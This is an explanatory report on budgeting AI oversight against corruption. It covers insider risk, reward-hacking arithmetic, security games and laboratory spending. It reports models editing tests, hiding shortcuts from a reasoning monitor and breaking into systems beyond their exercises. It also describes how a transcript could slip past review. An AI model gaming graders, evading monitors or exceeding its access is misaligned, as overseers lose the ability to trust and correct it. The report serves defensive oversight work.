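An insider programme can easily become a system for watching employees' private lives. The evidence in the OpenAI case includes questions about building a recorder, which prosecutors say came from a chatbot account belonging to Alfozan's wife. A company that sells a chatbot might be tempted to search its employees' and their families' conversations for warning signs. A developer can avoid much of this by monitoring the pipeline rather than employees' private lives. It needs to know who edited a grader or closed an alert, and it can usually find out without reading anyone's private messages.

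Secrecy also slows research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more when a company protects ideas than when it protects model weights, because ideas come up in everyday conversation. If outside experts could no longer see how a developer tests its models, they might miss the flaws that bounties are meant to uncover, and safety research would suffer. Limiting who can edit a pipeline causes few of these problems.

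Cases with a foreign connection may lead companies to distrust employees because of their nationality. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, in 2022 after critics said it encouraged bias against people of Chinese origin. Ames and Hanssen were both born in the United States. A company that excluded foreign nationals from sensitive work would lose many capable people, and an attacker could still approach the remaining staff. Some employees do face particular pressure, for instance if a government can threaten their relatives. They need confidential help and are less likely to ask for it if the company already treats them as suspects.

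The conflict with whistleblowing is harder to resolve, because a developer that games its own tests benefits when fewer employees can see the results. It could also threaten staff to keep them quiet. OpenAI's exit agreements put former employees' vested equity at risk if they criticised the company, and OpenAI dropped those terms in May 2024 after the news site Vox reported on them. Delayed stock could deter bribery without silencing whistleblowers, but only if the company can't take it away from someone who reports a safety problem.

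Narrow access can weaken deterrence even if nobody intends it to. In the earlier audit example, employees' reports raised the chance of detecting a false pass from 20 to 28 per cent. If compartmentalisation cut the chance that an employee reports a false pass from 10 to 2 per cent, the overall chance of detection would fall to about 22 per cent. The penalty needed to deter a $500 million gain would then rise from about $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion.

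California's SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers within the company. Internal reporting is of limited use if senior managers are behind a false safety result, so employees also need a protected route to a regulator. Requiring several employees to approve each safety result has the same weakness, because one executive may be able to pressure all of them. At least one approver should therefore work for an outside evaluator that the developer can't dismiss.

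## When the adversary is the model itself

Bribes, fines and forfeited shares work on people who care about money. An AI model can also corrupt the pipeline that oversees it, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face to get a test's answers, but it has no salary to lose and no obvious use for cash. A developer therefore can't compare C and P in dollars. During training, the developer can compare rewards instead, but for a deployed model there may be no suitable unit.

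### The developer pays for the search

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task as its designers intended. For example, a model asked to repair a program might edit the tests that check the repair. The model's gain is the extra reward, and training reinforces the trick whether or not the model has anything like an intention to cheat.

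An outside attacker has to pay to find such a flaw, but in training the developer pays, because every attempt at a task is also a chance to stumble on a shortcut. Suppose a shortcut turns up by chance in one of every 10,000 attempts, and each attempt costs ten cents of computing (both figures are invented). The first discovery then costs about $1,000. Training makes the shortcut more common after that. If each round raises its odds by 5 per cent, it will turn up in half of all attempts after about 190 rounds.

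A longer training run gives the model more chances to find flaws in the grader that it can exploit, so a developer that spends more on training without spending more on the grader makes its pipeline easier to corrupt.

### How often a grader must catch shortcuts

Suppose honest work on a task earns an average reward of 0.3, an undetected shortcut earns 1 and a detected one loses F. If the developer detects a share p of shortcuts, each one earns (1 − p) − pF on average. Training favours honest work only when that is less than 0.3, which requires

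p > 0.7 ÷ (1 + F).

This is the audit formula for firms with reward in place of profit, except that honest work also earns a reward. With no penalty, the developer must catch more than 70 per cent of shortcuts. With F = 4, a penalty four times the reward for a perfect answer, the threshold falls to 14 per cent.

The required rate also depends on how well honest work does:

| Average reward for honest work | No penalty | F = 1 | F = 4 | F = 9 |
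|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (an impossible task) | 100% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 35% | 14% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

A developer that sets oversight to suit the average task can therefore catch too few shortcuts on some tasks. With F = 4, catching 15 per cent of shortcuts is enough where honest work earns 0.3, but not on an impossible task, such as a repair whose tests contain a mistake. Training would still reinforce shortcuts on the impossible task, and the habit could spread to other tasks.

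Penalties are much cheaper than checks. Suppose a careful check costs two cents and catches 80 per cent of the shortcuts it covers. With no penalty, the developer has to check at least 87.5 per cent of attempts, which costs $87,500 over a run of 5 million. With a penalty of F = 4, it has to check only 17.5 per cent, which costs $17,500.

False alarms limit how far a developer can take this. If it wrongly penalises 10 per cent of honest attempts and F is 4, honest work earns 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 4, or −0.13 on average. A model that earned zero for doing nothing would then score better by not attempting the task.

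### Training against the detector

The calculation treats p as fixed, but training can change it. In another invented example, a model takes shortcuts in 10 per cent of its attempts. Nine-tenths of these shortcuts are open, and the developer catches 40 per cent of them. The rest are quiet, and the developer catches 5 per cent of them. Overall, the developer catches 36.5 per cent of shortcuts, far more than the 14 per cent required when F = 4.

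An open shortcut earns −1 on average, though, and a quiet one earns 0.75, well above the 0.3 for honest work. Training therefore removes the open shortcuts and reinforces the quiet ones. If quiet shortcuts eventually make up half of all attempts, cheating will have increased fivefold, but the developer will flag only 2.5 per cent of attempts, down from 3.65 per cent at the start.

As with the cheapest path, deterrence depends on the lowest detection rate among the shortcuts a model can find. A penalty above 13 would deter the quiet shortcuts here. Deterring a shortcut that the developer catches only 1 per cent of the time would take a penalty above 69, which is so large that even rare false alarms would outweigh the reward for honest work.

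Something similar happened in a small training run at Google, which accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), mentions of shortcuts in that reasoning fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

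According to the report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more common over the run. The report also found that talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without visibility of the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, there were about 459 silent ones at the end for every 112 at the start. A developer that judged the run only by the model's words would have thought that cheating had more than halved.

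*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

In any case, a developer can easily keep at least one detector out of training and use it only to measure how often the model takes shortcuts. If the detector used in training shows fewer shortcuts and the separate one doesn't, the model has probably learned to evade the first. Developers shouldn't rely on written reasoning alone, since even at the start of Google's run, the model's written reasoning omitted about one in nine shortcuts.

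### Rewarding a model for fooling its overseer

A developer can also measure how easy a grader is to fool by rewarding a model for fooling it. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes such an experiment with a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A small language model sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program guesses words in order of similarity to the clue and stops when it hits a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it guesses.

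An overseer, which is also a program, determines the reward by judging the clue. The researchers deliberately gave some overseers flaws. A negligent overseer ignored two of the four bad words, so it overrated clues close to them. A biased overseer halved the clue's measured similarity to two bad words, which had much the same effect. In some runs, the model also earned a bonus that grew as the flawed overseer's reward rose above a flawless overseer's.

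The experiment compared three methods of oversight. In the first, the overseer estimated the score unaided. With target lists, the model named the words its clue was meant to suggest, and the overseer decided whether the program would guess them all. With critiques, another model challenged the list by naming bad words that the program would guess too early, and the overseer only had to decide whether any challenge was right.

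| Method | Overseer | True score without bonus | True score with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | No flaws | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Unaided | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Unaided | Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Target lists | Negligent | 2.70 | 2.35 |
| Target lists | Biased | 2.76 | 2.38 |
| Critiques | Negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Critiques | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 |

Without the bonus, the unaided negligent overseer put the score at 4.22, so the trained model fooled it even without a reward for doing so. With the bonus, the overseer's estimate fell by 5 per cent, to 4.00, while the true score fell by 38 per cent, so someone who saw only the estimates would have missed most of the damage.

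The same bonus cut the true score by 13 per cent with target lists and by 3 per cent with critiques. A developer could compare its own graders this way, or look for the smallest bonus that lowers true performance by, say, 10 per cent. That is probably the closest one can get to measuring the cost of corruption in training.

The experiment also gives some idea of the resources better oversight requires. A flawless overseer needed about nine comparisons per clue when unaided, 4.5 with target lists and just over two with critiques. However, each training step with critiques took roughly twice as much compute as a step with target lists, because there was another model to train.

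Target lists stopped helping when the researchers replaced the language model with a program that sampled random clues and kept whichever earned the most reward. With the bonus and a negligent overseer, the true score was 1.09 with target lists and 1.12 without them. Critiques still helped, giving a true score of 3.07. A grader that works against one model may therefore fail against another that is better at finding its flaws.

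The study may also have tested critiques under easy conditions. A reader commented that the best possible challenge in this game is always correct, whereas in a real dispute a convincing objection can be wrong. Neither target lists nor critiques can correct a bias in the overseer's final judgement.

The method needs a trustworthy score for comparison, so for real work a developer would have to use tasks that experts had already checked at length. It also produces a model trained to deceive its overseer, which the developer should keep isolated and delete afterwards.

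### Deployed models as insiders

Once a model is deployed, nobody scores every action it takes, so the inequality no longer applies. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations should treat models in high-stakes roles as insiders. Models now have authorised access to sensitive systems, including classified US military networks, and can take harmful actions that nobody intended. US definitions of insider risk require little more than that, since they cover unwitting harm. But most of the rules refer to "a person", so existing programmes may not cover models.

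Evidence of harmful actions no longer comes only from staged scenarios. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet.

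Nobody bribed the models in these incidents, most of which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes partly to "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". The testers had also switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so such behaviour should be rarer in ordinary use. At Google, Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage.

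Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, reach a similar view from the study of human insiders. Martin is a former director of security for the UK Parliament. The paper describes people and AI systems with the same list of traits, including how deliberately an insider acts, how far outsiders direct it, how well it hides and how much it can reach. Some defences against human insiders also apply to AI systems. Test results can stand in for a CV, and monitoring can continue after the model starts work. A developer has an advantage over an employer because it can run thousands of tests on a model before giving it access.

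Deterrence carries over to models much less well. The smallest bribe worth taking depends on what the insider would lose if discovered, which for people is mostly wages, liberty and reputation. If a model would lose nothing by being discovered, the earlier formula puts its smallest bribe at zero, no matter how good the monitoring is.

Martin and Mercer are unsure whether anyone could hold an AI system meaningfully accountable. When they discuss deterring AI insiders, they mean deterring the outsiders who might plant or manipulate one. Instead of paying a bribe, such an outsider may only need to slip instructions into something the model reads.

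Requiring several approvals may also add less protection when the approvers are models than when they are people, who can decide independently whether to report a corrupt request. Three copies of the same model might respond identically, and would then protect the pipeline no better than one. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different companies check one another. This should help, although models trained on much the same text may share some weaknesses.

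Discovery can also come too late for punishment to have much effect. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a January 2026 incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company found the incident only in August, when penalizing that model would have deterred nothing. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### Changing what a model has to gain

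During training, a developer could reward a model for reporting flaws in the grader, much as a bounty rewards a person. In the example above, a quiet shortcut earned 0.75 on average, so a confirmed report would have to earn more than that. But honest work earned only 0.3, so the model would also do better by hunting for flaws than by doing its job. The developer could reduce this problem by rewarding each flaw only once. Even then, it would be training the model to get better at finding flaws, and it could reward only those it could confirm.

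For deployed models, Pistillo and colleagues recommend defining which behaviour disqualifies a model from access and revoking access promptly when it occurs. Revocation limits the damage whatever the model's motives, but its value as a deterrent is much less certain. A model that wasn't trying to keep its access would carry on as before, and a model that was trying to keep it would have a reason to hide its misconduct or disable the monitor.

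A developer might instead offer a model something in return for revealing hidden aims, such as a promise to preserve a copy of it or donate to a cause it names. The developer would find it hard to tell whether the model's stated preferences were real or just a product of its training. The model would have little way of checking that the developer would keep its promise. A reward for confessing could also lead a model with no hidden aims to invent some.

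Martin and Mercer mention the cheaper idea of telling a model in its instructions that it is a happy and loyal employee. They think this might make some models more trustworthy, but note that training models to follow instructions tends to make them easier to manipulate. Anyone who can insert new instructions could presumably replace the ones about loyalty.

Another proposal is for a body such as the AI Security Institute to keep records of wrongdoing by AI systems. The records would probably have little effect on the models, but a developer could lose customers over a bad record, and money is the right measure of a developer's incentives. None of these proposals has enough evidence behind it to justify spending less on monitoring. Limits on a model's authority are a safer investment because they don't depend on its motives.

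### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July. Misalignment means aims or behaviour the developer did not intend. The report argued in part that the models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm.

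Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this case for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

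The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, although it redacted nothing.

The reason for the low rating matters more to an oversight budget than the rating itself. A model's limited abilities protect the pipeline at no cost to the developer, but only until the developer replaces that model with a more capable one. Anthropic notes in its report's limitations that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

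A developer would do better to budget for the next model than for the current one. It could approximate the next model by giving the current one more time, more compute and the monitor's code, then test whether it gets past the monitor. This is the capacity rule with a model as the chosen attacker, and it requires no estimate of what the model would gain. However, a model might misbehave only when the stakes are very high, and convincing tests of such situations may cost more than evaluators will pay.

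## A worked budget for one release decision

Suppose a criminal has found a hidden flaw in a new AI model. If the developer's release checks miss it, the criminal could use it to steal $20 million from the model's users. All figures in this case are invented.

The criminal has three ways to make sure the flaw survives: pay a contractor $100,000 to leave out test examples that would expose it, spend $1 million breaking into the grading server to change the scores, or spend $3 million bribing the employee who approves the release.

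The developer can defend each path:

| Defence | Cost to the developer | Attacker's cost before | Attacker's cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-checking the contractor's data | $0.5 million | $0.1 million | $6 million |
| Isolating the grading server | $1 million | $1 million | $8 million |
| Two-person approval | $0.3 million | $3 million | $9 million |

It can also release the model in stages. This costs $2 million and cuts the criminal's gain to $5 million.

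### Which combinations work

Two-person approval achieves nothing on its own, because the criminal would pay the contractor instead. It looks like the best buy because each dollar spent on it adds $20 to the cost of bribery.

| What the developer buys | Spending | Cheapest path | Criminal's gain | Gain minus attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0.1 million | $20 million | $19.9 million |
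| Server isolation and approval | $1.3 million | $0.1 million | $20 million | $19.9 million |
| Server isolation, approval and staging | $3.3 million | $0.1 million | $5 million | $4.9 million |
| Data re-checks, server isolation and approval | $1.8 million | $6 million | $20 million | $14 million |
| Data re-checks, approval and staging | $2.8 million | $1 million | $5 million | $4 million |
| Data re-checks, server isolation and staging | $3.5 million | $3 million | $5 million | $2 million |
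| All four | $3.8 million | $6 million | $5 million | −$1 million |

Without the data re-checks, the $1.3 million for the server and the approvals is wasted. Staging reduces the gain, but the attack remains very profitable. With all three defences and no staging, the criminal still makes $14 million. Only the three defences and staging together, at $3.8 million, satisfy the deterrence rule.

Whether $3.8 million is worth paying depends on how much a successful attack would cost the developer. If it would cost $40 million, the budget is worth paying when the chance of such an attack would otherwise be above 9.5 per cent. A developer with only $2 million to spend can't deter this criminal. It should probably choose staging, which also limits the harm from flaws that nobody planted or concealed.

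### Limiting what a false pass can unlock

A gain cap works against every path, including those the developer hasn't discovered. Without staging, the developer would have to raise the cost of all three known paths above $20 million and hope that no undiscovered path cost less.

Staging only works if someone looks for flaws during the first stage. Suppose that stage reaches 10 per cent of users for four weeks and would bring the criminal $2 million. If the developer has a five-in-six chance of finding the flaw in that time, the criminal's expected gain is

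$2 million + (1/6 × $18 million) = $5 million.

If the chance is only one in two, the expected gain is $11 million and the budget is inadequate. A patient criminal might also leave the flaw unused until the full release, giving up $2 million to avoid alerting anyone. The developer therefore has to search for flaws itself rather than wait for reports of theft.

The main cost of staging is the profit lost to delay. Suppose 5 per cent of a developer's revenue depends on the new model and half of that is profit. Making 90 per cent of customers wait four weeks would then cost $2 million at a developer with annual revenue of about $1.2 billion and $86 million at one with $50 billion. The larger developer would need a cheaper cap unless the criminal's gain were also much bigger.

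Narrow permissions may be cheaper. If the model handles payments, the payment system could cap transfers at $1,000 per customer per day unless a person approves more. A criminal who could exploit 500 customers for ten days would then gain at most $5 million. If customers make 200,000 larger payments a year and each approval takes $5 of staff time, the limit costs $1 million a year, plus any business lost from customers who leave because of it. The payment system has to enforce the limit, because a compromised model might not follow an instruction to stay within it.

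A developer can also make test results expire. If the criminal would earn the $20 million evenly over a year, a pass that lasts three months limits the gain to $5 million, provided the next test catches the flaw. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a basic outside audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, so three extra tests a year would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million. Each retest needs new questions and different people, or the criminal may get another false pass without spending anything more.

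With an independent second check, one false pass is not enough to get the release approved. If the second evaluator would cost $2 million to corrupt, the cost of the adversary's cheapest path in the example rises from $6 million to $8 million, unless both evaluators rely on the same contractor's data.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded outside evaluators among five principles for AI legislation, and Anthropic has begun working with some. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans to give such evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would act as a gain cap only if a release depended on their approval. The developer has to pay fees, commit staff time and accept some risk, since people with that much access are insiders whom an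 attacker could recruit.

### Splitting the money across paths

A Stackelberg security game is game theorists' standard way to divide limited protection among several targets. The defender commits to a pattern of random checks, and the attacker learns the pattern and picks the most profitable target. Police at Los Angeles International Airport and the US Federal Air Marshals have used these games to plan patrols. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using them to allocate checks on training data, evaluations and deployed models.

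Let cᵢ be the chance that the defender checks target i. As *AI for Social Impact* (2020) sets out, the attacker's expected payoff there is

cᵢ × (payoff if checked) + (1 − cᵢ) × (payoff if unchecked).

The defender should usually concentrate resources on the targets most attractive to the attacker until those targets are all equally attractive. A procedure in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022) does this by covering each target until the attacker's payoff falls to a chosen level or the resources run out.

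In another invented example, a team can check only one of three test suites before each release. A false pass is worth $20 million to the attacker on the cybersecurity suite, $10 million on the fraud suite and $5 million on the privacy suite. A check always catches a false pass, and the attacker then gets nothing.

| How the team divides its checks | Cybersecurity | Fraud | Privacy | Attacker's best expected gain |
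|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 33% | 33% | 33% | $13.3 million |
| Always the most valuable suite | 100% | 0% | 0% | $10 million |
| In proportion to value | 57% | 29% | 14% | $8.6 million |
| By the security-game method | 67% | 33% | 0% | $6.7 million |

The team can leave the privacy suite unchecked because attacking it would gain an adversary only $5 million, less than the $6.7 million available from either of the others. If the team could average 1.25 checks per release, the gain from each of the other two would also fall to $5 million, and any further checking should include the privacy suite.

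Punishment makes complete deterrence possible. If getting caught costs the attacker $5 million, the team must check the cybersecurity suite 80 per cent of the time, the fraud suite 67 per cent and the privacy suite 50 per cent. That averages about two checks per release.

Spending on defences should make paths that lead to the same gain cost the attacker the same amount. The release budget doesn't do this exactly, because defences come in fixed sizes, and the three paths end up costing the attacker $6 million, $8 million and $9 million. If the developer could buy part of a defence at a proportional price, reducing the attacker's cost on the server and reviewer paths to $6 million would save the developer about $436,000 without changing the cost of corruption.

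The payoffs are hard to estimate. Kim and colleagues note that a developer would need to know how much each piece of corrupted data changes a model's behaviour, even when several contributors collude. They also warn against judging targets by average error rates. Coding tasks may fail often with minor consequences, while rarer failures in medicine could do far more harm.

Staff aren't interchangeable. A specialist in medical data may not be able to inspect a server, so the ideal division of checks may be impossible with the people available. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) accounts for this by specifying which targets each resource can cover.

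### How easily the answer breaks

The $3.8 million budget has a small safety margin. It fails if the cost of corrupting the contractor's data falls by more than a sixth, from $6 million to below $5 million. If that cost halved every eight months, it would fall that far in about two months. A budget meant to last a year at that rate would have to start with a corruption cost of about $14 million.

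If all attack costs fell tenfold, the cheapest path would cost $600,000 and the criminal would make $4.4 million. AI is already making some technical attacks much cheaper, though it may do less to reduce the price of a bribe. Even if only the server attack became ten times cheaper, the cost of corruption would fall to $800,000.

More caps might not be enough. Even if a further cap cut the gain by another three-quarters, to $1.25 million, the criminal would still profit. The developer might have to delay the release or remove the feature that makes the flaw valuable.

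The estimate of the gain could also be wrong. Staging lets the criminal keep a quarter of the gain, so the budget fails if the full gain is more than $24 million. An estimate of $15 million to $30 million would be fairly precise by the standards of the earlier examples, but it includes values on both sides of that threshold.

The calculation doesn't work for a state that wants the flaw for spying, because its gain has no clear price. The developer should use the capacity rule instead. An attacker in RAND's class 4, typically a state-sponsored group, has $10 million to spend. All three defended paths cost less than that, so the $3.8 million budget isn't enough.

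Some of those costs may also be lower for a state. If $4 million of the $9 million needed to corrupt two approvers reflected the criminal's own risk of prison, a state that didn't fear prosecution would need only $5 million. Staging may not help much either, since a state might want access to a single company or ministry that is among the first users. The developer should keep such customers out of the first stage and pay testers to attack each path with the skills and time of a class 4 group.

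### When to reopen the budget

A budget is probably wrong if the people responsible can't name the cheapest way for an adversary to subvert oversight, or if spending has risen for a year without making that method more expensive. A list of methods that includes only technical attacks is also a bad sign, because it suggests that nobody has asked how large a bribe a contractor or reviewer would accept. If a hired tester corrupts a result for $50,000 when the budget assumes it would cost $6 million, the developer should use the tester's figure.

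Some events should prompt a new calculation straight away. The thresholds in the table apply to the release example, with everything else unchanged.

| Event | What to recalculate | The budget fails if |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger AI model becomes available to attackers | Cost of breaking into the server | It falls below $5 million |
| The developer changes its data contractor | Cost of corrupting the data | It falls below $5 million |
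| The model gains users or access to more money | The criminal's full gain | It rises above $24 million |
| The developer shortens the first stage or searches less | Chance of finding the flaw in that stage | It falls below 78% |
| Testers or bounty hunters find a new path | Cost of that path | It is below $5 million |

A false pass also becomes more valuable when outsiders, such as insurers, start relying on the result. The developer is more likely to miss this change, so it should ask its main customers and regulators at least once a year which decisions depend on its results.

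### What laboratories spend

No leading laboratory appears to publish what it spends on checking a single release, or on protecting those checks from corruption. The closest available figures are for safety work as a whole. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026. Anthropic cautions that this share understates the total effort because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

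Anthropic's stock-market filing allows a rough conversion into dollars. A Chinese summary of the filing, 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), reports revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026 and compute and infrastructure costs of 48 per cent of that, or about $7.8 billion. According to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), at least 73 per cent of the compute spending went on things other than serving paying customers.

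If that 73 per cent was all research and development, and the July share held for the whole half-year, safety work used about $340 million of compute. The true figure may well be lower, because the 73 per cent also includes free users and internal use. The invented release budget of $3.8 million is about 1 per cent of the $340 million. But Anthropic's safety work includes research with no direct role in a release decision, so the comparison doesn't show whether its pipelines are well protected.

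In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. Gan cites an estimate that about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development, but the estimate doesn't separate safety from other research.

Gan's paper mainly models how much compute a laboratory should give to safety research, and when. Its baseline gives safety 5 per cent of compute and assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Raising the share to a constant 14.8 per cent, which leaves less for customers, cuts that chance to 57.7 per cent. Using more of the safety compute early, with the same total loss to customers, cuts it to about 51 per cent. These results depend heavily on the assumed risk, and the model doesn't include anyone trying to corrupt a test. Still, a similar argument supports securing a grading server early,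 because doing so protects every later release that uses the server.

Staff numbers are also uncertain. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested from a rough estimate that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. *How much of AI labs research is safety* uses an AI model to classify laboratories' publications by title. Publications are a poor guide to spending on monitors, because a company has good reason not to publish the details of how it protects its monitors.

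Anthropic has disclosed figures for two of its monitoring systems, IT之家 reports. One checks AI agents' actions before they happen. In August 2026 it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about 0.002 per cent. The other reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers.

An attacker might therefore only need to keep the transcript out of the top 50, even if it is flagged. How hard that is depends on the automated checks, which Anthropic could test with planted examples. If each human review took an hour and cost $200 (invented figures), reviewing 50 transcripts a week would cost $520,000 a year. Reviewing 1,000 a week, or 1 per cent of flagged transcripts, would cost $10.4 million a year.

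### What public evaluators spend

Public evaluators have much smaller budgets than the laboratories. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has $11 million, and NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) describes a request to raise this to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year. The current budget would pay for fewer than three releases like the one in the example. The UK's AI Security Institute lists more than £15 million in grants among its resources, but these fund research and don't show what it spends on its own tests.

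Small budgets can make models look less dangerous than they are. In July 2026, a UK institute warned that cheaper tests may understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). An evaluator that stops after spending $10,000 on computing has learned little about what a criminal could do with $1 million. Test reports should therefore state how much the evaluator spent, so that developers can compare that amount with the budget of the attacker they want to deter.

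Better disclosure would make real budgets easier to compare. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all their computing by purpose, including monitoring, and publish a summary. They intend this to verify a slowdown in AI development, and think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. An error of that size could still hide large changes in a category as small as monitoring. Companies would also need to report salaries, outside audits and the cost of delayed releases, which a computing log doesn't include.
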